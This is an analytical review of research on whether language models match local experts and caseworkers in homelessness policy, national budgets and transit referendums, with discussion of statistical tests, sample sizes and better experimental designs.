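*The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge* (Calderon, Reichart and Dror, 2025) proposes a stricter way to decide whether a model can stand in for a human judge. Researchers set aside one person at a time and compare that person's answers, and the model's, with everyone else's. The model passes if it does about as well as, or better than, at least half of the people, and the result is unlikely to be due to chance. The standard version requires at least three people and between 50 and 100 examples. With two experts in each city, setting one aside leaves only one for comparison.

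*AltRA-Test* (Omar, Dror and colleagues, 2026) adapts the idea for cases where different people judge different examples. The test repeatedly draws three human answers for each example and replaces one of them with the model's. The model passes if disagreement within the group rises by no more than 10%, after allowing for chance variation. About 100 examples are often enough.

They also address low human agreement directly. They measure it on a scale where 0 is what chance would produce and 1 is perfect agreement, and they recommend the test only when people score at least 0.2. In simulations, a model that answered at random never passed when human agreement was above 0.1, but began to pass below that. Taking 25% as the chance level, the experts' top choices can be put on roughly the same scale:

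| Scenarios | Inter-expert agreement | Corrected for chance |
|---|---|---|
| Barcelona | 50% | 0.33 |
| Johannesburg | 50% | 0.33 |
| South Bend | 20% | −0.07 |
| Universal | 33% | 0.11 |

The scores for Barcelona and Johannesburg are above the recommended minimum, although ten scenarios are too few to be sure. South Bend's score is in the range where random answers can pass, and the score for the universal scenarios is close to that range. GPT-4.1's lead over the human experts is largest in South Bend, where the comparison is least informative.

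A model would not necessarily pass the test in Barcelona or Johannesburg. Omar and colleagues ran the test on 20 collections of human judgements with 18 models, some of them much newer than GPT-4.1. With an ordinary step-by-step prompt, the models passed in 71 of 201 cases. Human agreement in a collection of judgements about persuasiveness was 0.31, close to the level in those two cities. None of the 11 models tested on that collection passed.

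The homelessness benchmark already has enough scenarios for such a test, with 120 across the three cities that have experts. If three experts in each city ranked the options in all of that city's scenarios, researchers could check whether GPT-4.1 agrees with the experts as closely as another local expert would. They could also look separately at the scenarios where the experts agree, as Elangovan and colleagues recommend when experts often disagree. The main difficulty would be finding nine people with the necessary knowledge and time.

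### How often the six models agreed with one another

Le Coz and colleagues also compared the six models with one another on all 160 local scenarios. Any two models other than Granite chose the same policy about 70% to 80% of the time. Granite, the smallest of the openly available models, shared fewer top choices with the rest. These figures are more precise than those for the experts. With 160 scenarios, the 95% interval around 75% runs from about 68% to 82%.

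The models resembled one another more than the local experts did, and more than GPT-4.1 resembled the experts. The models' full rankings were also fairly similar, with taus between 0.31 and 0.65 for each pair. The least similar pair was about as close as GPT-4.1 and the Barcelona experts, whose tau of 0.32 was the highest between GPT-4.1 and local experts in any city.

Even so, two models would give a charity different recommendations in about a quarter of dilemmas. Le Coz and colleagues emphasised this in the first version, concluding that the choice of model affects the policy advice. In an appendix, they add that the models' top choices were less alike in Johannesburg than in Barcelona or South Bend. The models also agreed less with the main local expert in Johannesburg. GPT-4.1's average of 55% in that city, which includes the second expert, may therefore overstate how well models in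 general handle it.

In the first version of the paper, Le Coz and colleagues compared the models' justifications using ROUGE-L, which measures how far two texts use the same words in the same order. The scores were well below 0.4, and the researchers concluded that the models justified their choices differently. In the revision, they switched to Sentence-BERT, which represents the meaning of each text as a list of numbers and compares the lists. The similarities ranged from 0.71 to 0.84.

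Sentence-BERT is the better tool because two models can give the same reason in different words. But the new scores probably overstate how similar the reasoning was. All the justifications for a scenario discuss the same city, organisation and four policies, so they would score as similar even if the models disagreed. "Vouchers reach the most households in Barcelona" and "vouchers would push up rents in Barcelona" are about the same subject but support opposite decisions. To interpret a score of 0.8, a reader would need to know the typical score when two models choose different policies.

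For a charity seeking policy advice, agreement between two models appears to be a poor check on that advice. If GPT-4.1 agrees with another model in 75% of scenarios and with a local expert in 50%, then in at least 25% of scenarios the two models agree on a policy that the expert did not choose. A second local expert would be more likely to reveal that a decision is contested, because the two experts would disagree more often than GPT-4.1 and a second model would.

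## What changed when the prompt named the city

Le Coz and colleagues tested the city instruction in one city, Johannesburg. When they added it to the prompt, four models' first choices matched a local expert's more often, even in scenarios that already described Johannesburg. The test used only 20 scenarios, and some possible explanations for the results don't depend on a model having learned anything about the city.

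### The Johannesburg test

The researchers suspected that the experts had pictured their own cities when ranking the universal policies. If so, asking a model to consider an expert's city might bring its choices closer to that expert's.

The researchers used the four models not made by OpenAI: Granite 3.1 8B, Mixtral 8x7B, Llama 3.3 70B and DeepSeek V3. Each model chose one policy for each of the 10 local scenarios that the original Johannesburg expert had ranked and each of the 10 universal scenarios. It answered once with the ordinary prompt and once with the city instruction added, for a total of 160 answers. They then counted how often each model's choice was the expert's favourite.

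| | Ordinary prompt | City instruction added |
|---|---|---|
| Universal scenario | No information about place | City's name and a request to consider it |
| Local scenario | Description of local conditions | The same description, the name and the request |

In general, the models agreed with the expert more in the local scenarios than in the universal ones, and more with the instruction than without it. The phrase "in general" allows for exceptions among the four models. Le Coz and colleagues show the percentages only in a chart, and their text gives the direction of the differences but not their size. Each set has ten scenarios, so one changed answer moves a model's score by 10 percentage points, and a visible gain in the chart could come from a single scenario.

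In the first version of the study, Le Coz and colleagues concluded that models align more closely with a local expert when asked to focus on the context. They are more cautious in the abstract of the January 2026 revision, where they call their analysis exploratory and recommend using models together with "contextual calibrations" and local expertise.

The test did not include GPT-4.1 or GPT-4.1 Mini, which used a longer four-step prompt, so the results don't show whether the instruction would raise GPT-4.1's agreement with Johannesburg's experts above 55%. The first version's warning that models can show "context-blind rigidity" relied heavily on comparing GPT-4.1 with the experts. The four models in the Johannesburg test did change some of their choices when the researchers asked them to consider the location.

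### Two different sets of dilemmas

The higher agreement in local scenarios may come from the dilemmas themselves rather than from the description of the city. GPT-4.1 wrote the local and universal scenarios in separate batches, with different dilemmas and different policies. Almost any two judges will agree when one option is clearly better than the other three, and the Johannesburg set may have contained more dilemmas of this kind.

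The universal policies might also be harder to compare because they can't mention real institutions or neighbourhoods. An expert choosing between two vaguely described programmes has to imagine the details, and a model may imagine different ones. In that case, more specific policies could raise agreement even if the details came from an invented city.

GPT-4.1 matched the original Johannesburg expert in five local scenarios and two universal ones, but it matched the original South Bend expert in six of each. If local descriptions reliably increased agreement, it should have matched the South Bend expert more often in the local scenarios too. The gap in Johannesburg could also easily be chance, because a difference at least that large, in either direction, would occur about 35% of the time if the two sets of scenarios were equally easy to match.

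The comparison between the two prompts is more reliable because each model answered the same dilemmas both times, so differences in difficulty between the local and universal sets can't explain a gain within either set.

### The name, the request and the wording

The city instruction names a city and asks the model to use that name. In a universal scenario, either the name or the request could change the answer. In a local scenario, the name adds little, so any real gain probably comes from the request.

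The request might make a model consider details it would otherwise neglect. It might also make the model use more of what it learned about Johannesburg in training. Either effect would be useful to a charity.

A less useful possibility is that the request changes a model's preferences in the same way for every city. For example, it might make a model favour resident-led projects because these seem more sensitive to local conditions. If the Johannesburg expert also likes such projects, agreement will rise even though the model has used no knowledge of Johannesburg. The researchers could have checked this by telling the models that a universal scenario took place in Barcelona, but they did not try a wrong city. If agreement with the Johannesburg expert had risen just as much, the gain could not have come from local knowledge.

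A location field can affect what a model writes even when the location is given as "Unknown". In *Unintended Effects of Geographic Conditioning in Large Language Models*, Col and Chan (2026) added users' locations to prompts unrelated to place, such as a request for a metaphor about time, and counted how often the answers mentioned the location. For Llama 3.1 8B, the rate was 0.04% with no location, between 0.48% and 2.86% with "Unknown", and between 21.6% and 31.7% with a real country.

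The country's name had a much larger effect than the empty profile. Some of the "Unknown" cases were odd phrases, such as "in the kingdom of Unknown", which don't suggest a real place. The experiment measured mentions of places, so it can't show whether an "Unknown" location would change a choice between housing policies. Still, it would be sensible to test separately the effects of naming the city and of asking the model to consider the location.

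The order of answer and explanation could matter too. The published prompt asks for the choice before the justification, and a model writes from beginning to end, so the justification can't influence the choice. If a model mentions Johannesburg's shelters after choosing, this doesn't show that the shelters affected its choice. The request to consider the location might have a larger effect if the model wrote out its analysis first.

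Adding any sentence to a prompt might also change some of a model's choices more or less at random. But random changes would not usually produce a consistent gain, which is a point in the finding's favour. Suppose the instruction makes a model replace some of its answers at random. An answer that already matched the expert's will stop matching, while one that didn't has only a one in three chance of becoming a match. If a share *m* of the answers matched at first and a share *q* then change, the expected change in agreement is:

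- *q* × (1 − 4*m*) / 3

If a model's answers changed at random, its agreement with the expert would fall on average whenever it started above 25%. For example, if a model matched the expert 40% of the time and 30% of its answers changed at random, agreement would fall by an average of 6 points. So random changes are a poor explanation for a consistent gain in the local scenarios, as long as the models started above 25%. They are a slightly better explanation in the universal scenarios if the models started below 25%, as GPT-4.1 did with the Johannesburg expert.

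### What the expert was judging

The Johannesburg expert may have had Johannesburg in mind when ranking the universal policies. If so, the expert and the models were answering different questions until the instruction named the city. Agreement could then rise because their answers were about the same place.

That would still be a practical benefit. Someone who runs a shelter in Johannesburg may not think to mention the city when asking for advice, and adding its name would clear up the misunderstanding. But if the expert judged the universal scenarios without a particular city in mind, the instruction would have made the models answer a narrower question than the expert did. It would then be hard to attribute greater agreement to local knowledge. The experts could have settled this by saying which place, if any, they had imagined.

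The two Johannesburg experts chose the same policy in only half of the local scenarios. In the other half, a model that switched to the original expert's favourite might have switched away from the second expert's. The researchers could check how often this happened without collecting more human judgements, because the second expert has already ranked the local policies.

### How many changed answers are needed

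Each model answered the same scenarios with and without the instruction. McNemar's test compares the number of scenarios where the model matched the expert only with the instruction to the number where it matched only without it. The test excludes scenarios where the model matched both times or neither time, because they are no evidence that the instruction helped or hurt.

If the instruction had no effect, gains and losses would be equally likely, like heads and tails. The probability of six gains and no losses, or the reverse, is then:

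- *p* = 2 × (1/2)⁶ = 0.031

Researchers usually call a result statistically significant when *p* is below 0.05. Five gains and no losses give 0.063, so one model needs at least six gains out of ten scenarios. With one loss, it needs eight gains, and with two losses, it can't reach the threshold.

A model that already matched the expert half the time has only five answers left to improve. Even a rise from 50% to 100% agreement would not be significant on this test.

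This exact version of McNemar's test is stricter than it needs to be. *The McNemar test for binary matched-pairs data* (Fagerland, Lydersen and Laake, 2013) recommends a "mid-*p*" version, which counts only half the probability of the observed result. *TRIAGE*, a guide to evaluating medical AI, notes that researchers often prefer it for small and moderate samples. With it, five gains and no losses are enough for significance (*p* = 0.031), but half of all the answers would still have to change in the expert's favour.

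Combining the four models gives 40 pairs of answers in each set of scenarios, but these provide less evidence than 40 independent pairs would, because they all involve the same ten dilemmas and the same expert. The models also tend to make similar choices. If the instruction draws attention to one important detail in a dilemma, three models might switch to the expert's choice together, and counting that as three independent successes would exaggerate the evidence.

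A safer method is to treat each dilemma as one observation, counted as a gain if more of the four models moved toward the expert than away, and as a loss if more moved away. With no losses, a significant result would still require at least six gains. This is easier to achieve than six gains by one model, because any of the four could produce the gain in a given dilemma.

The test is also too small to detect realistic improvements. Suppose the instruction makes 15% of a model's answers start to match the expert's and 5% stop matching, for a true gain of 10 points. With ten scenarios, the exact test would detect this gain only about 0.1% of the time. It would detect even a 30-point gain, with 35% improving and 5% getting worse, only about 7% of the time. A non-significant result would therefore be very weak evidence against the instruction.

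Researchers usually choose a sample large enough to detect a real effect 80% of the time. If *g* is the share of gains and *l* the share of losses, the approximate number of scenarios they need is:

- *n* = [1.96 × √(*g* + *l*) + 0.84 × √(*g* + *l* − (*g* − *l*)²)]² / (*g* − *l*)²

The values 1.96 and 0.84 correspond to the 0.05 threshold and the 80% chance of detection. The formula gives these results for one model:

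| Answers that start to match | Answers that stop matching | Net gain | Scenarios needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15% | 5% | 10 points | 155 |
| 25% | 15% | 10 points | 312 |
| 25% | 5% | 20 points | 57 |
| 35% | 5% | 30 points | 33 |

Losses matter because they make a net gain harder to distinguish from random changes. Detecting a 10-point net gain requires twice as many scenarios when 40% of the answers change as when 20% do.

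The existing benchmark could support a better test if the experts ranked more of its scenarios. Johannesburg's 40 local scenarios would be nearly enough to detect a gain of 25 points. The three cities with experts have 120 in total, still too few to detect a 10-point gain reliably.

### A test that would isolate the effect

A better experiment would present the same dilemma in several versions, with the same four policies each time. A charity might have to choose between overnight shelter beds, a programme shelter, rent vouchers and job training, for example. The versions would differ only in what they revealed about the location:

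| Version | Information about the location |
|---|---|
| No place | None |
| Right city | Johannesburg's name |
| Wrong city | Barcelona's name |
| Local facts | Conditions in Johannesburg, without its name |

The prompts naming the right and wrong cities would use the same sentence and the same request to consider the location. The difference in agreement with local experts between these prompts would show how much the name "Johannesburg" in particular helped. Comparing the wrong-city prompt with one that names no place would show the effect of mentioning any city and asking the model to consider it.

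The local facts could include that many overnight shelters charge by the night and that Johannesburg must provide temporary accommodation after some evictions. If these facts helped more than the city's name, a charity would do better to describe its situation than to name only its city. If the name helped as much as the facts, the model had probably already learned the relevant conditions or could infer similar ones.

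Even with the city's name removed, a model might recognise South Africa from an amount in rand or a court's name, so the researchers would have to replace those details. They could also ask the model to guess the city after it had made its choice. A list of facts also wouldn't capture everything the experts consider. Le Coz and colleagues describe experts responding to sources of exclusion such as ethnicity in South Africa, which a short description might leave out.

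A further version could ask the model to consider location without naming a place, to measure the effect of the request alone. The researchers should also put the location in the same part of the prompt each time. Col and Chan found that Claude Sonnet 4.6 mentioned the user's country in 16.0% of answers when the location came just before the question, but in only 3.8% when it was in the system prompt (the background instructions that a developer gives a model). GPT-5-nano showed the opposite pattern, mentioning the country in 9.3% of answers when the location came just before the question and 12.2% when it was in the system prompt.

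The experts should know which city they are judging. Several experts in Johannesburg would rank the policies for their city, and the researchers would use those rankings to score all the versions. If they also asked experts in Barcelona to rank the same policies for Barcelona, they could test whether naming each city moves a model toward agreement with that city's experts.

Let JJ be the model's agreement with Johannesburg experts when the prompt names Johannesburg, and JB its agreement with Barcelona experts under the same prompt. BB and BJ are the corresponding results when the prompt names Barcelona. The local effect is then:

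- local effect = (JJ + BB − JB − BJ) / 2

A positive local effect would mean that the model agreed more with each group when the prompt named that group's city. If naming either city raised agreement with both groups by 10 points, the local effect would be zero.

Each model should answer every version several times, with the policies in different orders. Repetition reduces the influence of chance in a model's answers, but it can't make up for a small number of dilemmas. If the instruction's effect varies between dilemmas by an amount *B* (as a variance), and random variation between runs adds *W*, the variance of the average result is:

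- (*B* + *W* / *k*) / *n*

Here *k* is the number of runs and *n* is the number of dilemmas. More runs reduce only the second part, while more dilemmas reduce both.

With 155 dilemmas, four versions, five runs and four models, the experiment would need 12,400 model answers, which software could collect automatically. Three experts in one city would each have to rank the policies in all 155 dilemmas, while the original experts each ranked them in 20.

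### Which models the finding covers

No published study seems to have repeated the Johannesburg test with models released in 2026. The finding covers only the four older models in the original test.

The closest recent work addresses other questions. *Can Large Language Models Represent Urban Publics?* (Cai, Hu and colleagues, 2026) used an affordable-housing experiment to study how well models represent the public. *Can AI Reason Like an Urban Planner?* (2026) compared models with professional planners. It found that models were good at broad analysis and at combining knowledge from different fields, but had persistent trouble interpreting the rules of particular jurisdictions and applying procedures in context. This suggests local knowledge was still a weakness in some newer models, though it doesn't show whether naming the city would help.

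The effect of the city instruction could be larger or smaller in current models. A model that pays close attention to a local description has less to gain from a reminder, but one that knows more about Johannesburg could make better use of the name when the prompt contains no other local information. As models improve, the effect might therefore shrink in scenarios with a local description and grow in those without one, so a new test should report the two separately.

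## Local conditions in budgets, transport and housing triage

Researchers have also tested how models respond to local conditions in national budgets, city transport and housing triage (deciding who gets scarce housing first). Some models gave different answers for different countries or cities. But only the housing research compared a model's answers with decisions by people who work on the problem locally, and its prompts left out the local rules.

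### How four models divided two national budgets

Benavides Cantos and Garrido-Merchán asked GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4, DeepSeek-V3 and Grok-4 to divide a national social budget among twelve areas, from pensions and health to justice and the environment. In April 2026 they put the question to each model six times for Spain and six times for Germany, which produced 48 budgets. The prompt told the model to act as a public policy expert and described the country:

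| | Spain | Germany |
|---|---|---|
| Budget | $390 billion | $1.2 trillion |
| Share of GDP | 26% | 28% |
| Problems listed | Youth unemployment of about 28%, a housing crisis, rapid ageing, underfunded long-term care, regional inequality, rural depopulation | Ageing, integrating over two million refugees, costs of the energy transition, housing shortages in large cities, the east-west economic divide |

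GPT-4o and DeepSeek divided the budget in almost the same way for Spain and Germany. Claude's largest item was pensions and older people in Spain (25.6%, compared with 19.7% in Germany) and health in Germany (25.7%, compared with 22.4% in Spain). Grok gave slightly more to migration in Germany (4.8%) than in Spain (3.4%).

The average shares for pensions and older people were:

| Model | Spain | Germany |
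|---|---|---|
| Claude | 25.6% | 19.7% |
| DeepSeek | 16.4% | 13.7% |
| Grok | about 11% | about 15% |
| GPT-4o | 7.9% | 8.0% |
| Average | 15.3% | 14.1% |

The paper's text doesn't give Grok's Spanish figure, but it can be calculated from the average. It shows that the two models whose pension shares changed most moved in opposite directions, with Claude giving pensions a smaller share in Germany than in Spain and Grok giving them a larger one. Both models received the same descriptions, so at most one can be right about what the difference between the countries implies for pensions.

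Repeated answers to the same prompt also varied. Claude's six Spanish budgets all gave pensions between 24% and 26%, but its German ones ranged from 15% to 26%. Spain's average was 5.9 points higher, and this difference is probably real, though a rough 95% confidence interval runs from 2 to 10 points. DeepSeek's share for health in Spain ranged from 7% to 24%. With that much variation within one country, six runs could easily be too few to detect a moderate difference between two countries.

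The published significance tests don't help here, because they compare the models with one another within each country. They also seem to overstate the evidence. Their test statistic, H, can't exceed the number of observations minus one. Four models with six budgets each provide 24 observations, so H can be at most 23, but the paper reports 49.5 for justice in Spain. The paper probably treats every sub-category of a budget as a separate observation, even though the sub-categories aren't independent, since all the shares in a budget have to add up to 100%.

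### The country and the list of problems

A model can respond to problems listed in a prompt without any knowledge of the country. Grok's larger migration budget for Germany is a reasonable response to the mention of two million refugees, but Grok might have also set a larger budget for an invented country with as many refugees. Swapping the lists, so that a prompt about Spain described Germany's problems, would have shown whether the budgets depended on the list or on the models' own knowledge of the country.

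Claude's budgets may reflect such knowledge. Neither list mentions hospitals or doctors, yet Claude gave health a larger share in Germany, which spends 9.9% of GDP on sickness and healthcare, the highest share in the EU, according to Euronews (2025). Claude also gave pensions a smaller share in Germany, which is consistent with actual spending. Benavides Cantos and Garrido-Merchán put Spain's pension spending at roughly 12.6% of GDP, which is about 48% of a budget worth 26% of GDP. In Germany, old-age and survivors' benefits made up 41.6% of social benefits in 2023, according to *Expenditure on social benefits by functions and country*, a table from Eustat, the Basque statistics office. The two percentages come from different sources, but they differ by about as much as Claude's pension shares for the two countries.

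Still, the lists could have produced the same result. Spain's list included underfunded long-term care, which would draw money toward older people, while Germany's included refugees and the energy transition, which would compete with older people for funding.

The lack of change in GPT-4o's budgets is easier to interpret. The model divided the money in nearly the same way even when the prompt described different problems. The prompt asked for an expert's proposal in light of those problems, but the Spanish budget gives readers little reason to think that GPT-4o considered them. The similar split isn't necessarily a mistake, because European countries spend their social budgets in broadly similar proportions.

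### Why actual spending is a different yardstick

All four models gave pensions far less than European governments do. They averaged about 15% of social spending, while the researchers used a reference figure of 40% to 45% for both countries. Eurostat's *Social protection statistics* puts old-age and survivors' benefits at a similar share, 44.4% of the EU total in 2022. The models also gave health 18.6%, compared with an actual share of 27.5%, and gave housing 8.7% in Spain, more than four times its actual share of about 2%.

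Part of the gap comes from mismatched categories. The main areas in the OECD's social spending database include old age, health, family, unemployment and housing, but not education, justice or the environment. The models had to fund all these areas from a sum equal to social spending alone. If a model put a quarter of the money into areas outside the database and divided the rest exactly as governments do, pensions would get about 32% of the whole budget instead of 42.5%. Compared with 32%, Claude's 25.6% for Spain would be a moderate shortfall, but GPT-4o's 7.9% would still be about a quarter of the expected amount.

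Benavides Cantos and Garrido-Merchán suggest that the models reflect public debate, in which housing and youth unemployment get more attention than pensions. They take the similar results for Spain and Germany as evidence that the bias comes from training data. The housing result has a simpler explanation, since both prompts listed housing as a national problem. But both prompts also mentioned ageing, so their content doesn't explain the pensions result.

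A bigger difficulty is that spending shows what governments pay for, while an expert advises on what they should do. Pension budgets are largely promised to people who have already retired or have paid contributions for decades. A government can't redirect that money next year just because youth unemployment has become more urgent. An expert asked to divide the whole budget from scratch might start from those commitments or describe an ideal, and the prompt contained no instruction about which to do.

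A housing scholar might think Spain should spend 5% of its social budget on housing. A model that proposed 5% would match this expert but would be farther from actual spending than a model that proposed 2%. A model that copied last year's accounts would score perfectly against actual spending, but its advice would be useless to a government that wanted to change its budget.

Actual spending is more useful for identifying budgets that nobody could carry out. For example, GPT-4o's Spanish budget leaves about $31 billion for pensions and older people, when pensions alone cost around $189 billion on the researchers' figures. But many different budgets would avoid that error, and past spending can't show which of them local experts would prefer. The study consulted no experts, so its results don't show whether describing the country brought any model closer to their views.

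### Simulated referendums in Chicago and Houston

Yan, Dai and Nie (2025), in *Addressing the alignment problem in transportation policy making*, had models vote on how to pay for public transport in Chicago and Houston. Each voter was an agent, a separate copy of the model told to represent one neighbourhood. There were 77 agents in Chicago and 88 in Houston.

The agents chose among 27 packages, each combining a sales tax (0.5%, 1% or 1.5%), a fare ($0.75, $1.25 or $1.75) and a fee for each car trip (nothing, $0.50 or $1). Before voting, an agent had to consider its neighbourhood's disposable income, spending on non-essentials and access to transport. It then ranked its five favourite packages. To find the winner, the researchers repeatedly eliminated the package with the fewest first choices and passed its votes to those agents' next choices, until one package had a majority.

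They also used a conventional transport model, a set of equations that predicts how people travel and how well off they are as a result. They adjusted it to match each city's transit use, ridership, fare income and transit budget. The table compares the packages that won GPT-4o's referendums with those that gave travellers the greatest total benefit in the transport model.

| | Sales tax | Fare | Fee per car trip |
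|---|---|---|---|
| Chicago, GPT-4o's vote | 1% | $0.75 | $0.50 |
| Chicago, transport model | 1.5% | $0.75 | $0.50 |
| Houston, GPT-4o's vote | 0.5% | $0.75 | $1.00 |
| Houston, transport model | 1.5% | $0.75 | $1.00 |

In each city, GPT-4o's agents chose the same winner in all ten rounds. The researchers had turned the randomness setting to zero, so the later rounds nearly repeated the first and add little evidence.

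Comparing the two referendums can't isolate the effect of the city's name, because the agents also represented different neighbourhoods and received travel times and costs that the transport model had calculated for their own city. Before any fee, for example, a car trip cost $5.43 in Chicago and $7.19 in Houston.

However, the travel figures don't obviously explain the result. With the lowest tax and fare, raising the driver fee from $0.50 to $1 would shorten a car trip by 1.1 minutes in Chicago and 0.9 in Houston, and a transit trip by 2.8 minutes in Chicago and 2.5 in Houston. On travel time alone, the agents in Houston had slightly less reason to want the higher fee, although an extra 50 cents is a smaller part of what driving costs there. Something else in the prompts may have mattered, such as the city's name or the description of current policy. The published sample prompt, for Chicago,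 gives the current sales tax as 1%, the rate that won.

Yan and colleagues suggest that GPT-4o may be sensitive to the political culture of Chicago and Houston. A vote for lower taxes in Houston fits that idea, but the vote for a higher driver fee there does not fit as easily. In the data they used, about 30% of trips in Chicago are by public transport, compared with 4% in Houston, and it would be surprising if residents of the more car-dependent city were keener to pay a dollar every time they drove.

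### What the transport model can check

The transport model contains real local data, so it can be used to check, in a limited sense, whether GPT-4o's choices suited each city. Of the 27 packages, the one Chicago's agents chose ranks second for total benefit to travellers in Chicago but tenth in Houston. The one Houston's agents chose ranks third in Houston and twelfth in Chicago. By this measure, each city's agents chose a package that suited their own city better than the other city's choice did.

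This is a modest success for GPT-4o, but it doesn't require any knowledge of Chicago or Houston. The agents had read travel times and costs from the same transport model that later scored their choices, so an agent that understood the table could do well even in an unfamiliar city.

A high score from the transport model also doesn't mean that the public would support a plan. Yan and colleagues designed the referendums because the plans that such models recommend often fail when the public gets a say. They did not compare the votes with a survey or a real referendum in either city, and they acknowledge that they are uncertain how well the agents reflect the communities they represent. Agents for poorer neighbourhoods tended to oppose higher taxes, as most people would expect, but a model could produce that pattern from a general idea of how income affects voting.

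Survey data would have provided a better check. *From Survey Personas to LLM Agents* (2026) describes a simulation with 514 agents, each with the characteristics and opinions of a real survey respondent. Researchers using such agents can at least start from what particular people said about transport. The agents in Chicago and Houston had only a neighbourhood's name and whatever GPT-4o had learned about it.

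### Adding neighbourhood data in Chicago

The researchers tested the effect of local facts more cleanly in Chicago. They ran the referendum on GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet with and without data on each neighbourhood, such as income, household spending and reliance on transit, and kept the city, the packages and the travel table the same. They did not repeat this test in Houston.

Without the data, GPT-4o chose Chicago's usual winner in all ten rounds, and Claude chose it in four. In the other six, Claude chose a package with the same fare and driver fee but half the sales tax. With the data, GPT-4o still chose the usual winner in eight rounds and chose a $1 driver fee in the other two. Claude chose the low-tax package in eight rounds and a similar one with a higher fare in the other two. The two models never chose the same package once they had the data, though they sometimes had without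 it.

If both models had used the data to infer what Chicago's residents want, their votes should have become more alike. There may be several reasonable ways to weigh a neighbourhood's income against its need for buses, so the divergence doesn't prove that either model was wrong. It does show that a model's choices still depend a lot on its own priorities when it is given accurate local facts.

GPT-4o's shift toward a higher driver fee may not have come from the neighbourhood data. A version with one agent that represented the average Chicago resident and received no neighbourhood data produced the same winners as the version with data, eight rounds to two.

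### Ranking homeless households in St. Louis

Pokharel, Farabi and colleagues (2025), in *Street-Level AI*, had a record of local practitioners' decisions, which the budget and transport studies lacked. They used assessments of homeless people in St. Louis, Missouri, from 2021 to 2024, covering 325 single adults, 698 families and 561 young people.

Each assessment contained a person's answers to the VI-SPDAT, a questionnaire that covers topics such as health, arrests and where the person usually sleeps. The answers add up to a vulnerability score, and people with higher scores are supposed to get help first. More than a thousand communities in North America have used the questionnaire. St. Louis also used a second score, which focuses on medical frailty.

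The records were confidential, so the researchers used models that could run on their own computers. They chose two small ones, Llama 3 8B and DeepSeek 7B, because the task required so many answers. A model saw two households at a time and decided which should have priority for transitional housing, a long-term programme with support from a case manager. The other household would get emergency shelter. The researchers sampled 40% of the possible pairs, about 97,000 comparisons for the families alone, and combined the results into a ranking. They then repeated the process to check whether the ranking stayed the same.

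The table shows how similar the rankings were, on a scale from 1 to −1, like Kendall's tau. Where there are two figures, they are for the first and second runs.

| | Single adults | Families | Young people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama's two runs | 0.25 | 0.13 | 0.20 |
| DeepSeek's two runs | 0.48 | 0.28 | 0.03 |
| Llama and the VI-SPDAT | −0.18, −0.19 | −0.07, −0.20 | −0.15, −0.16 |
| DeepSeek and the VI-SPDAT | 0.12, 0.07 | 0.22, 0.17 | 0.06, 0.04 |

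A household near the top of the list in one run could easily be near the bottom in the next. The questions that most influenced a model's ranking also changed from run to run, and often included ones the household had left blank. Agreement with the medical frailty score was no better, ranging from −0.03 to 0.16.

Inconsistency between runs doesn't fully explain the low agreement with the VI-SPDAT. If a ranking combines a stable judgement with random noise, and two runs have a correlation of *r*, the ranking's correlation with an outside score can be as high as √*r*. Llama's two rankings of single adults had a correlation of 0.25, so the limit was 0.5. The actual correlation with the VI-SPDAT was slightly below zero, so the stable part of Llama's judgement had little to do with what the questionnaire measures.

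### Agreement with caseworkers

Low agreement with the VI-SPDAT might be a good sign in a model, because the score has serious critics. *Toward AI Matching Policies in Homeless Services* (2025) reports that in Los Angeles, White clients tended to score higher than others and the questionnaire did not accurately capture how vulnerable a person was. Caseworkers can depart from the score when they know something about a household that the questionnaire missed.

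Pokharel and colleagues therefore checked how well each ranking predicted who had actually received intensive housing help. They measured the chance that a household that received this help ranked above one that didn't. A random ranking would score 0.5, and a perfect ranking would score 1.

For single adults, the VI-SPDAT scored 0.69, Llama about 0.62 and DeepSeek about 0.52. The 95% confidence intervals for the VI-SPDAT and Llama overlap, so the difference may be due to chance. For families and young people, every ranking, including those based on the official scores, scored between 0.50 and 0.57.

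Llama tended to rank single adults in the opposite order from the VI-SPDAT, yet both predicted caseworkers' decisions better than chance. Perhaps Llama's ranking reflected something that mattered to caseworkers and that the VI-SPDAT did not capture. The evidence for this is weak because only 68 single adults received intensive help.

The decisions are also an imperfect guide to what caseworkers thought best. A family can receive a flat only if one of the right size is free that day, so a caseworker who fully agreed with a model's ranking might still have had to give the only available place to someone lower on the list. This constraint could explain why nothing predicted the results for families, and it makes a low score there weak evidence that a model's judgement differs from a caseworker's.

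### Agreement with lay people

For a comparison with laypeople, Pokharel and colleagues reused an earlier experiment in which 458 online participants looked at ten pairs of households based on St. Louis records and decided who should get transitional housing. Because these cases were already public, the researchers could also test models that run on a company's servers. They gave the cases to eight models, including GPT-4, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Llama 3.3 70B.

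People who saw only basic details about the households, such as income and disability, favoured the household at greater risk of becoming homeless again in some pairs and the one at lower risk in others. Most models did the same. When people and models saw only a prediction of that risk, each followed one principle throughout. Some people always chose the household at higher risk, while others always chose the one at lower risk. Seven of the eight models chose the lower-risk household, and GPT-3.5 Turbo chose the higher-risk one.

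Pokharel and colleagues conclude that models behave much like lay people. The resemblance is in the pattern of choices, since they did not report how often a model and a participant made the same choice, and ten pairs are too few to measure that well. But when the participants had to predict the risk themselves before choosing, about a third switched to favouring households that were likely to do well, while the models showed no such change.

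The models that resembled lay people were mostly much larger than the two that ranked the St. Louis households, and they had an easier task. The results therefore don't establish that models' judgments resemble the public's and differ from professionals'. Nobody has tested whether GPT-4 would agree with the caseworkers.

### The missing local rules

None of the prompts in *Street-Level AI* mentioned St. Louis or its rules. They opened with a description of how "communities across the US" provide homeless services. The prompts described service providers as considering a household's needs and the available resources, but left out the principle behind the VI-SPDAT, that the most vulnerable come first.

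This omission could explain why Llama's rankings ran in the opposite direction. In the ten-pair experiment, seven of the eight models favoured giving transitional housing to households that would probably do well. If the smaller Llama model had the same preference, it would tend to rank the most vulnerable people last, even if it identified them correctly. Its rankings would then differ from the city's over whom the programme is for. The preference isn't unreasonable in itself, since hospitals often give priority to the patients who will benefit most.

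The rules also differ between cities and change over time. Los Angeles used to rank people with VI-SPDAT scores of 8 to 17 for permanent housing with support services, highest scores first. It now uses the score only to decide who is eligible, along with a revised questionnaire, as *Toward AI Matching Policies in Homeless Services* explains. A model that followed the old rule would rank a person with 15 points above one with 9, but under the new rule the score alone wouldn't decide who comes first. A model can't infer such a change from a household's answers, and its training data may describe the old rule.

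### More consistent rankings

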